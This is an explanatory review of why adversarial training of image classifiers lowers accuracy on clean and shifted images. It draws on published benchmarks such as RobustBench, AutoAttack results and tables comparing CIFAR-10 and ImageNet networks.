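# Why adversarial training costs accuracy on ordinary and shifted images

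## What adversarial training does and how its costs are measured

Adversarial training trains image classifiers, the programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture, to keep the same label when the picture is altered by small, deliberately chosen changes. Networks trained in the ordinary way fail almost completely on these altered pictures, which are called adversarial examples. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained an ordinary network that labelled 94.8% of test images correctly, but 0.0% once an attacker could shift each pixel value by about 3% of its range. After adversarial training, the same type of network labelled 49.0% correctly under the attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 86.8%. Adversarially trained networks also often do much worse than ordinary ones on rotated or lower-contrast pictures. Researchers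 disagree about why adversarial training reduces accuracy, and the answer would help determine whether a larger or better-designed network could avoid the loss.

### Image classifiers and their parts

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue values between 0 and 255. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, a much larger collection, has 1,000 classes, and networks usually read its images at 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers.

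A neural network turns these numbers into one score per class by passing them through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, most layers consist of filters, which are small grids of learned weights, typically 3 by 3. At each position in the image, a 3-by-3 filter multiplies the nine values beneath it by its nine weights and adds the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with large values where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) counts one filter for each pair of input and output maps, so a layer that reads 64 feature maps and produces 128 has 64 × 128 = 8,192 filters.

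The network converts the last layer's scores into probabilities, and the loss measures how poorly they match the correct class. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

The resulting function from image to label is the network's decision rule. One can picture it as boundaries that divide the space of possible images into classes. A network's capacity is the range of decision rules it can represent. Researchers usually approximate capacity by width (filters per layer), depth (number of layers) or the total number of weights. A network with a large capacity may still compute a simple decision rule.

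### Two training objectives

Write θ for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. Standard training solves

minimise over θ: the average of L(θ, x, y).

Adversarial training puts a second problem inside the first:

minimise over θ: the average of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of changes an attacker may make. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave adversarial training this form and showed that it works in practice. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the permitted change that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. The two steps alternate for every batch of images.

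Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of it is

new image = Π( current image + α · sign(∇L) ).

For each of the 3,072 numbers, the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every number up or down by the step size α. The projection Π then returns any number that has left the permitted range to the nearest value inside it. Suppose a pixel's original red value is 100, it may change by at most 8, and the step size is 2. The attack starts from a random value within that limit, say 105. If a higher value raises the loss at both of the next two steps, the first step moves the value to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection returns to 108.

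Mądry and colleagues used these settings on CIFAR-10, with seven steps for each image, so every update of the weights needs seven additional gradient computations. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) listed this computing time and a possible need for more training data as known drawbacks, and asked whether adversarial training also reduces accuracy.

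### What an attack budget permits

Defining the set S requires a size limit, called the attack budget ε, and a way to measure size. Researchers mostly use two measures, and they usually apply both to pixel values divided by 255, which puts the values between 0 and 1.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 levels on the 0–255 scale. It doesn't restrict how many values change, so the attacker may shift all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels at once.

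The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget therefore limits the total change across the image. With a budget of 0.5, a common choice on CIFAR-10, the attacker could change one colour value by 127 levels or all 3,072 values by only 2.3 levels each. An ℓ∞ attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times that budget.

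There is therefore no natural way to convert a budget in one norm into a budget in the other. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) paired an ℓ2 budget of 3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 because the two left ImageNet networks with about the same accuracy on unaltered images. The usual budgets are conventions that researchers chose so that no permitted change should alter an image's true label. Gavrikov and Keuper cite critics who think these budgets are too large because they allow changes that are easy to detect.

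### Why robust accuracy needs strong attacks

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the exact accuracy under every permitted change is intractable in general. Because an attack can miss harmful changes, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on this exact figure, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

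A network's robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps.

PGD can fail to find adversarial examples even when it runs for more steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to the fixed step size, which tends to make the search stall, and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any predicted labels, so a network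 can defeat PGD without being more robust.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to the image and uses no gradients. Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks with no random component, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. In 13 cases the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. One network's robust accuracy fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%, and another's fell from 31.4% to zero. On the second network, the cross-entropy version of PGD alone gave a robust accuracy of 89.48%, which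 is a good reason to use several different kinds of attack.

AutoAttack remains the standard tool, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes. The difference between its results and those of plain PGD has shrunk but not disappeared. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers under 100-step PGD and AutoAttack at 4/255. Eleven of them score 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack. Two networks also swap order, although they differ by only seven of the 1,000 test images under AutoAttack.

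RobustBench, the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, fixes the budgets (8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet) so that results from different laboratories are comparable. Its maintainers exclude networks that have zero gradients, make random predictions or run an optimisation for each prediction, because such designs often obstruct an attack without making the network more robust. They also flag an entry when Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 points, which is a sign of hidden gradients. In one such case, a longer run of Square Attack cut the measured robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. By July 2026 the leaderboard held 186 adversarially trained networks in the four categories that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined.

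### Shifted images and effective robustness

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between training and test images. It may be synthetic, as when someone lowers the contrast of existing photographs, or natural, as when the test photographs come from a different source. No attacker is involved, so the change does not depend on how the network responds to it.

Comparing accuracy on shifted images has a pitfall, because networks with a higher clean accuracy usually do better on shifted images too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that on a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set, clean accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly across 78 networks with standard training. They therefore defined effective robustness as

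ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is the network's clean accuracy, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted images, and β(acc₁) the shifted accuracy that standard networks with that clean accuracy typically reach.

Suppose a standard network scores 76% on clean images and 60% on blurred ones, and adversarial training lowers these scores to 64% and 50%. If other standard networks with 64% clean accuracy typically score 45% on the blurred images, the adversarially trained network's effective robustness is 50 − 45 = +5 points. But the original network is still better for classifying blurred images. Taori and colleagues call the change in accuracy on shifted images, such as these blurred ones, relative robustness. Here it is 50 − 60 = −10 points. Real tests have also found positive effective robustness alongside negative relative robustness. On sets of neighbouring video frames, scored by the worst frame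 in each set, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, while the average relative robustness for one common architecture, ResNet-50, was −8.5 points.

### Protection against one set of changes

If the loss is low for every change δ in S, the network is safe against those changes, but the adversarial objective does not constrain its behavior outside S. Many harmless changes lie far outside S. Rotating a picture by a few degrees can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white, a change of 255 levels when the budget allows 8. Halving the contrast around mid-grey moves a white pixel by about 64 levels.

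Laidlaw and colleagues found that training a network against one attack gives it little protection against others. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture against different attacks, then tested each network against all the attacks, including a spatial attack that slightly warps the image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ∞ attack (8/255) | Under ℓ2 attack (1.0) | Under spatial attack |
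|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Against ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Against spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |

The two norms' sets of permitted changes overlap, and training against one gives some protection against the other. Training against pixel changes gives almost no protection against warping, or the reverse. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) similarly found that existing defences on ImageNet gave little robustness to attacks absent from training.

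Apparent exceptions warrant the same suspicion as any other robustness figure. Mądry and colleagues reported that their network for handwritten digits, trained against ℓ∞ changes, also resisted large ℓ2 changes. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that training digit networks this way masks the gradients used by attacks in other norms, so at least part of that resistance may not be real. In their experiments, enlarging S to include several kinds of change usually added 5 to 10 points of error compared with networks trained against each kind alone.

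### The two costs and the proposed explanations

Adversarial training can reduce a single network's accuracy on both unaltered and shifted images, and the two losses are separate. Gavrikov and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 63.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, compared with 75.8% with standard training. On images with altered contrast, the adversarially trained network scored 29.3% and the standard one 83.6%. (The contrast test has only 16 broad categories, which is why the standard network scores higher on it than on the clean images.) Accuracy fell by 54 points on the contrast test and 12 on clean images, which suggests that the loss of clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the loss on shifted images.

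Each cost also depends on the comparison chosen. A leaderboard entry gives a robust network's clean accuracy but not what standard training would have achieved, so Bunzel subtracts the accuracy of either the best known standard network or a standard network with the same architecture. Under a shift, the choice is between effective and relative robustness. Shifts can also affect robustness to attacks. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether that robustness survives, using 23 shifts in the images and 6 kinds of attack unseen in training.

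Researchers have offered four main explanations for the costs:

- **Fragile features.** Some patterns in the data help to predict the label but can be reversed by a change within the budget (non-robust features), so a robust network has to give up the accuracy they provide.
- **Image frequencies.** Changes within the budget barely alter the balance between an image's coarse and fine detail, whereas a change of contrast or a rotation alters it a good deal, so adversarial training does not prepare a network for such shifts.
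- **Limited capacity.** A boundary that keeps every permitted version of an image on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images themselves, and a small network may be unable to represent it.
- **Decision rules that are too simple.** Training may settle on a simpler rule than robust classification needs, even in a network with the capacity, or the filter diversity, for a better one.

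## How much accuracy is lost on unaltered images

### The same architecture with and without adversarial training

The most direct measurements compare networks that differ only in whether their training included an attack. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained several sizes of ResNet from scratch on ImageNet, using the same learning rates and 90 passes through the data for both standard and adversarial training. Gavrikov and colleagues took their figures from these networks and added XCiT-S12, a transformer. The adversarially trained networks in the table were trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

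| Architecture | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 52.49% | 17.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80% | 63.86% | 11.9 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 76.97% | 68.41% | 8.6 |
| XCiT-S12 | 81.97% | 72.34% | 9.6 |

For ResNet-50, the share of misclassified images rises by half, from 24% to 36%. The loss is smaller in the larger ResNets, a pattern examined in later experiments on network size. The XCiT-S12 row is weaker evidence than the others because the standard and robust versions came from different providers and share only their architecture. Some of the 9.6-point loss may therefore come from other differences in training.

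### Averages over published networks

Four architectures are a small sample. Gavrikov and Keuper compared 71 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with standard networks of the same 13 architectures. Their data include CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, standard networks | Clean accuracy, robust networks | Loss in points | Robust accuracy, robust networks |
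|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 86.9% | 5.3 | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.7% | 62.2% | 10.5 | 29.0% |
| ImageNet | 78.5% | 60.7% | 17.8 | 30.8% |

This comparison has two flaws, which probably bias the losses in opposite directions. Some of the robust networks had learned from extra images, but Gavrikov and Keuper trained their standard networks without any. Croce and colleagues note that extra data clearly improves both clean and robust accuracy, so the CIFAR losses are probably too low. For ImageNet, Gavrikov and Keuper replaced their own standard networks, which performed poorly, with pretrained ones from timm, a public library. Different training recipes for those networks may account for part of the average loss of 17.8 points, which is higher than all four losses in the first table.

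Individual networks can also differ considerably from the averages. The clean accuracy of the standard CIFAR-10 networks has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, nearly as large as the 5.3-point loss.

Bunzel made a similar comparison with the leaderboard's 186 networks, using published accuracies for the standard versions. About half of the robust networks had an architecture with no published standard accuracy, and for nearly all of these Bunzel substituted the figure for a related architecture. Where the architectures matched exactly, the average losses were:

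- 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 (41 networks)
- 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 0.5 (9 networks)
- 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 at ℓ∞ 8/255 (10 networks)
- 8.5 points on ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255 (30 networks)

The exact matches are also safer to use because the substitutes seem to contain an error. Including the substitutes raises the average loss on CIFAR-100 to 17.5 points. For the top-ranked network on CIFAR-100, Bunzel reports a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a loss of 20.21 points, which implies that the standard version would score 95.34%. Bunzel uses the same figure for that architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. A standard WideResNet-28-10, a common architecture in this research, reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100.

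The average accuracy loss on ImageNet is about half as large in Bunzel's sample as in Gavrikov and Keuper's. Most of the difference comes from the robust networks, whose average clean accuracy was 73.1% in Bunzel's newer sample and 60.7% in the older one.

Leaderboard averages also include networks that are little help in estimating how much accuracy is usually lost in gaining robustness. Of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ category, four have a robust accuracy below 2% on RobustBench, so their clean accuracies of 89% to 94% come with almost no robustness. Another has a clean accuracy of only 44.7% because its developers trained it for mathematically provable robustness, a stricter goal.

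All these figures are also averages over classes, so accuracy may have fallen much more in a few classes than the average suggests. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes with 1,000 test images each, so a loss of 5.3 points means 530 more errors. There could be 53 in every class or 530 in a single one.

The loss may be uneven across classes. Salman and colleagues describe a task in which two classes differ only in the value of one pixel, by an amount δ. A network trained to ignore any change up to ε cannot separate the classes if δ is smaller than ε. They used this example to explain differences between datasets, but the reasoning also applies to classes within one dataset. A network should lose more accuracy in telling apart two dog breeds that differ in fine detail than in telling a dog from a truck. The larger losses on CIFAR-100 fit this account but are not strong evidence for it, because CIFAR-100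 also has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10.

### How the loss grows with the budget

Salman and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 at five ℓ∞ budgets, and Tsipras and colleagues trained a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10 at three.

| ℓ∞ budget | ImageNet clean accuracy | Loss in points | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 75.80% | – | 92.20% | – |
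| 0.5/255 | 73.73% | 2.1 | – | – |
| 1/255 | 72.05% | 3.8 | – | – |
| 2/255 | 69.10% | 6.7 | 89.64% | 2.6 |
| 4/255 | 63.86% | 11.9 | 86.54% | 5.7 |
| 8/255 | 54.53% | 21.3 | 79.57% | 12.6 |

Each doubling of the ℓ∞ budget multiplies the accuracy loss by about 1.8 on ImageNet and about 2.2 on CIFAR-10. The loss is therefore roughly proportional to the budget, with no sign of a threshold below which robustness causes no loss or above which the loss stops growing.

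The table also shows that comparisons between datasets depend on the budgets used. At the usual budgets of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, the networks lose similar amounts of accuracy (11.9 and 12.6 points). When the ImageNet budget is also 8/255, the ImageNet network loses 21.3 points.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) introduces a form of adversarial training that needs less computation because it uses a single gradient step per image. With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, this method gave clean accuracies of 89.0%, 85.7% and 79.8% at budgets of 2, 4 and 8/255, all within one percentage point of the results from Tsipras and colleagues.

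The same experiments show that a small loss of clean accuracy can mean adversarial training has failed. At 8/255, the simplest single-step method produced networks with a clean accuracy of 84.9%, five points higher than the new method's, but their robust accuracy under AutoAttack was zero, against 42.4% for the new method. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. Clean accuracies are worth comparing only between networks that a strong attack has shown to be robust.

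Adversarial training shows the network only altered images, which explains at most part of the lost accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues tested this by leaving half of each training batch unaltered. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7%, still 7.5 points below standard training, and robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%.

### Cases where clean accuracy rises

Adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training images are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set and found this effect mainly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It was weaker on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet reduced to a few broad classes. They attribute the effect to the attack working as data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with modified copies of its images. A network that has seen few digits benefits from learning that small pixel changes don't matter.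 As the training set grew, the benefit shrank, and the adversarially trained networks eventually became less accurate than the standard ones.

On the full MNIST training set, adversarial training with a small ℓ2 budget of 0.5 slightly raised clean accuracy, from 99.31% with standard training to 99.41%, or ten more correct images out of 10,000. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, accuracy fell to 97.79%.

Very small budgets produced similar gains on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues found that adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.03 raised WideResNet-50-2's accuracy from 76.97% to 77.26%. This budget lets the attacker change one colour value by about 8 levels, or every value in the image by 0.02 of a level, so training against it offers almost no protection. The gain is small enough to be chance, and ResNet-50 did not improve at any budget.

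Bunzel found robust networks that were more accurate on unaltered images than their standard counterparts at the usual perturbation budgets, by at most 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 (ℓ2) and 0.39 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 advantage depends on a substituted architecture. When the architectures match exactly, the best robust network is 0.84 points behind. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the standard networks' accuracies from their original training recipes, even where newer recipes give better results, so the robust networks' small advantage may reflect better training in general.

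A larger exception occurs when a network is adapted to a new task. Salman and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, replaced the last layer, and trained the new layer in the ordinary way on each of twelve other image collections. The best adversarially trained networks had a higher average clean accuracy than the best standard ones on all twelve. On CIFAR-10, they reached 95.5%, against 81.3% for the standard networks. When the researchers retrained every layer, the advantage shrank but remained on nine of the twelve. Adversarial training on ImageNet therefore lowers accuracy on ImageNet but produces internal features that are often more useful for other tasks. These results don't show that a network can be robust on the new task without losing accuracy, since the final training included no attack.

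### The strongest networks

The newest networks on the leaderboard date from 2024. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 is a WideResNet-94-16, which has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. Bunzel instead names MeanSparse, a modified version of this network, as the most robust because it scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. However, according to RobustBench, an attack adapted to the modification reduces that score to 73.10%, which is lower than the original network's.

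The best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.5%, which is 5.8 points higher than the robust network's. RobustBench's standard network, a WideResNet-28-10, scores 94.78%, a lead of 1.1 points. But that comparison favours the robust network, which is much larger and trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The most robust WideResNet-28-10 has a clean accuracy of 92.16% and a robust accuracy of 67.73%. Its clean accuracy is 2.6 points lower than that of the standard network with the same architecture, even though it trained on 20 million synthetic images and the standard network used none.

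On CIFAR-100 the remaining loss is larger. The top network on RobustBench has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy, while the best standard network reaches 96.08% clean accuracy. For WideResNet-28-10, the most robust version scores 73.85% on clean images, 6.9 points below the standard version's 80.75%. Some entries recover much of the loss by combining a standard network with a robust one. One such pair has 83.08% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy is less than a point below the top network's.

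The highest ImageNet figures come from a much larger training run. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained ViT-g/14, a transformer with a billion weights, on more than a billion web images, about a thousand times as many as ImageNet contains, and then on ImageNet itself. Its clean accuracy is 83.9% and its robust accuracy is 71.0% at 4/255. The clean figure is above the median of 82.6% that Bunzel calculated for published standard networks, but 7.1 points below the best of them, which reached 91.0%.

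Researchers still use smaller networks as the reference point for robustness on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, from November 2026, treats a transformer called Swin-L as state of the art, with 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% robust accuracy on 1,000 test images. Wang and colleagues, who measured robust accuracy on 5,000 images, list a Swin-L at 78.9% clean and 59.6% robust, so differences of two or three points between such reports may mean little.

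The gap has narrowed over time. On ImageNet, Bunzel's yearly average clean accuracy for robust networks rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best standard accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.0%, so the gap fell from 25 points to just under 14. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 12.4 points to 8.1 over the same years. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that using features from image-generating models as an additional training signal improves both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

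## How much accuracy changes on altered images

Adversarial training almost always lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but it can raise or lower accuracy on altered ones. Published results range from a gain of 29 points on one kind of blur to a loss of 54 points at low contrast.

Gavrikov and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing standard and adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered images. The sets come from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), which compared networks with people.

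### The test images and the human baseline

Twelve of the sets each apply one kind of change to photographs, usually at several strengths. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) introduced these changes. The other five sets alter the style of the image: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs converted to the style of a painting, and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

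Each image belongs to one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or truck, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 6.25%. An ImageNet network produces probabilities for 1,000 classes. The test averages these within each category (over all the dog breeds, for example) and takes the category with the highest average as the network's answer.

For the human baseline, 90 people completed 85,120 trials in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain. These limits make the comparison fairer, because the networks process each image in a single pass.

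The photographs in the twelve graded sets come from ImageNet's training set, so the networks were trained on the unaltered versions. This probably inflates the scores for mild changes, perhaps more for standard networks than for robust ones.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50 and the transformer XCiT-S12, with standard training and with adversarial training at ℓ∞ 4/255. The changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

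| Altered images | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | Change | XCiT-S12, standard | XCiT-S12, adversarial | Change | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 83.6 | 29.3 | −54.4 | 98.9 | 47.6 | −51.3 | 66.1 |
| Uniform noise | 38.0 | 26.3 | −11.7 | 55.6 | 40.5 | −15.2 | 55.4 |
| Rotation | 73.9 | 64.1 | −9.9 | 81.4 | 70.7 | −10.7 | 84.5 |
| Greyscale | 97.2 | 91.3 | −5.9 | 98.9 | 96.9 | −2.0 | 88.7 |
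| Opposite colours | 95.6 | 91.1 | −4.6 | 98.8 | 96.9 | −1.9 | 88.8 |
| Fine detail only (high-pass) | 33.7 | 30.7 | −3.0 | 69.8 | 37.0 | −32.9 | 46.4 |
| Equalised frequency strengths | 70.7 | 68.0 | −2.7 | 91.1 | 82.1 | −8.9 | 75.9 |
| Sketches | 61.3 | 60.5 | −0.8 | 71.1 | 70.8 | −0.4 | 91.6 |
| Blur (low-pass) | 39.0 | 38.5 | −0.5 | 46.7 | 39.8 | −7.0 | 56.1 |
| Local scrambling, partly coherent | 52.7 | 54.4 | +1.7 | 59.4 | 58.9 | −0.5 | 58.3 |
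| Edge drawings | 23.8 | 25.6 | +1.9 | 37.5 | 31.9 | −5.6 | 87.1 |
| Shifted frequency phases | 49.1 | 53.4 | +4.3 | 62.1 | 56.6 | −5.5 | 55.1 |
| Local scrambling, incoherent | 51.0 | 57.5 | +6.5 | 64.2 | 61.0 | −3.1 | 63.9 |
| Painting styles | 34.4 | 43.3 | +8.9 | 57.8 | 48.8 | −9.0 | 47.1 |
| Silhouettes | 48.1 | 58.8 | +10.6 | 61.9 | 63.8 | +1.9 | 75.3 |
| Local scrambling, coherent | 49.1 | 64.3 | +15.1 | 55.1 | 66.5 | +11.4 | 60.8 |
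| Conflicting shape and texture | 17.4 | 43.1 | +25.6 | 25.6 | 46.8 | +21.3 | 77.6 |
| Published mean | 54.5 | 53.1 | −1.4 | 68.9 | 60.6 | −8.3 | – |

### Large changes behind a stable mean

ResNet-50's mean barely moves, from 54.5% to 53.1%. Yet nine of its scores fall, eight rise, and the average change in either direction is about 10 points. Much depends on which sets the average includes. Without the contrast set, the other 16 scores would rise by 2.2 points on average. (The plain averages of the 17 scores are 54.0% and 52.9%, slightly below the published means, probably because the means cover a different selection of difficulty levels.)

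The largest gain, from 17.4% to 43.1%, shows that the network relies more on shape, not that it is more accurate in the ordinary sense. If an image shows an elephant's outline filled with a lion's skin, the test counts "elephant" as correct, although the image supports either answer. Without this set of images, ResNet-50's average loss would be 2.8 points instead of 1.1. In the 2021 tests, Geirhos and colleagues found the same shift toward shape in ResNet-50s trained with ℓ2 budgets, and it grew with every increase in the budget.

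Silhouettes have no texture, so a network that relies on shape should do better on them. ResNet-50 gained 10.6 points, which is only 17 of 160 images, but ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50-2 also gained, by 15.0 and 6.9 points. The gain on edge drawings is three images out of 160 and could easily be chance.

Adversarial training also makes networks' errors more like people's. Gavrikov and colleagues measured how often networks and people are right or wrong on the same images, beyond the agreement expected by chance. On this scale, where 100% is complete agreement, ResNet-50's score rose from 17.9% to 24.7% with adversarial training, while its mean accuracy fell slightly.

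XCiT-S12 gained accuracy on only three sets and lost accuracy on fourteen. It started above ResNet-50 on every set, so it had more accuracy to lose. On painting styles, for example, ResNet-50 gained 9 points to reach 43.3%, while XCiT-S12 lost 9 and fell to 48.8%. Some of XCiT-S12's losses may also be due to its two versions having different origins. Even so, the adversarially trained XCiT-S12 beat the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on all 17 sets.

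### Low contrast

The contrast test moves every pixel value towards mid-grey. With values between 0 and 1 and a contrast level c, the formula is

new value = c · old value + (1 − c)/2.

The scores in the table average five contrast levels (50%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%). At 10% contrast, black (0) becomes 0.45 and white (1) becomes 0.55. People scored 66.1% on these images. ResNet-50 scored well above that without adversarial training and less than half of it with adversarial training. Training against ℓ2 changes lowered its accuracy nearly as much, to 32.1%.

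A larger network helps only a little. The adversarially trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 scored 23.6%, 29.3% and 33.1%. Three XCiT networks, with 26 million to 104 million weights, all scored between 47% and 49%.

The same loss appears on CIFAR-10, where it grows as contrast falls. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compares a standard network with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with many kinds of corruption at five severities. At the mildest reduction in contrast, the adversarially trained network was 8.1 points less accurate, about the same gap as on unaltered images. At the next four severities the gap was 9.6, 11.6, 16.1 and 30.4 points. At the highest severity, the standard network scored 85.7% and the adversarially trained network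 55.3%, a gap some 22 points larger than on unaltered images. Fog, which also reduces contrast, produced a similar series that ended at 76.6% against 44.2%.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on shifts such as snow and painting styles at gradually increasing strength. It found that the ranking of networks can change with the strength of the shift, so a test at one strength can give the wrong impression of the whole shift.

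Training on random noise instead of adversarial examples also lowers accuracy on low-contrast images. Ford and colleagues trained networks on images with Gaussian noise, and these networks did even worse than the adversarially trained one. At the most severe contrast reduction, they scored 19.4% and 18.0%, depending on how much noise the training included. On ImageNet, noise training cut another network's accuracy from 9.7% to 2.8% at the same severity.

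One possible reason for this effect is that both kinds of training may teach a network to disregard small differences in brightness, including the faint edges of a low-contrast photograph. At 5% contrast, black and white differ by only about 13 of the 255 levels, and most edges in a photograph are weaker than that. With a budget of 4/255, an attacker can erase any edge of up to 8 levels by raising the darker pixel by up to 4 levels and lowering its brighter neighbour by up to 4. Random noise also makes faint edges unreliable. None of these experiments tests this idea directly, and Gavrikov and colleagues propose a different explanation based on image frequencies.

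Training on images with altered colour and contrast may offer a remedy. In the 2021 tests, Geirhos and colleagues found that three networks trained without labels did unusually well at low contrast. They attributed this to the alterations used in training, which included colour distortion, because networks trained with labels and the same alterations did just as well. None of these networks had adversarial training, so it is unclear whether colour distortion would restore the accuracy lost to it.

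### Noise and blur

Most of the evidence that adversarial training can help also comes from CIFAR-10-C. Ford and colleagues measured these accuracies, averaged over five severity levels.

| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | +29.1 |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | +23.5 |
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | +19.0 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | +15.5 |
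| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | +11.3 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | +8.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | +6.8 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9% | 82.8% | +2.9 |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | −0.7 |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | −0.7 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | −2.0 |
| Elastic warping | 84.8% | 81.8% | −3.0 |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | −6.9 |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | −15.2 |
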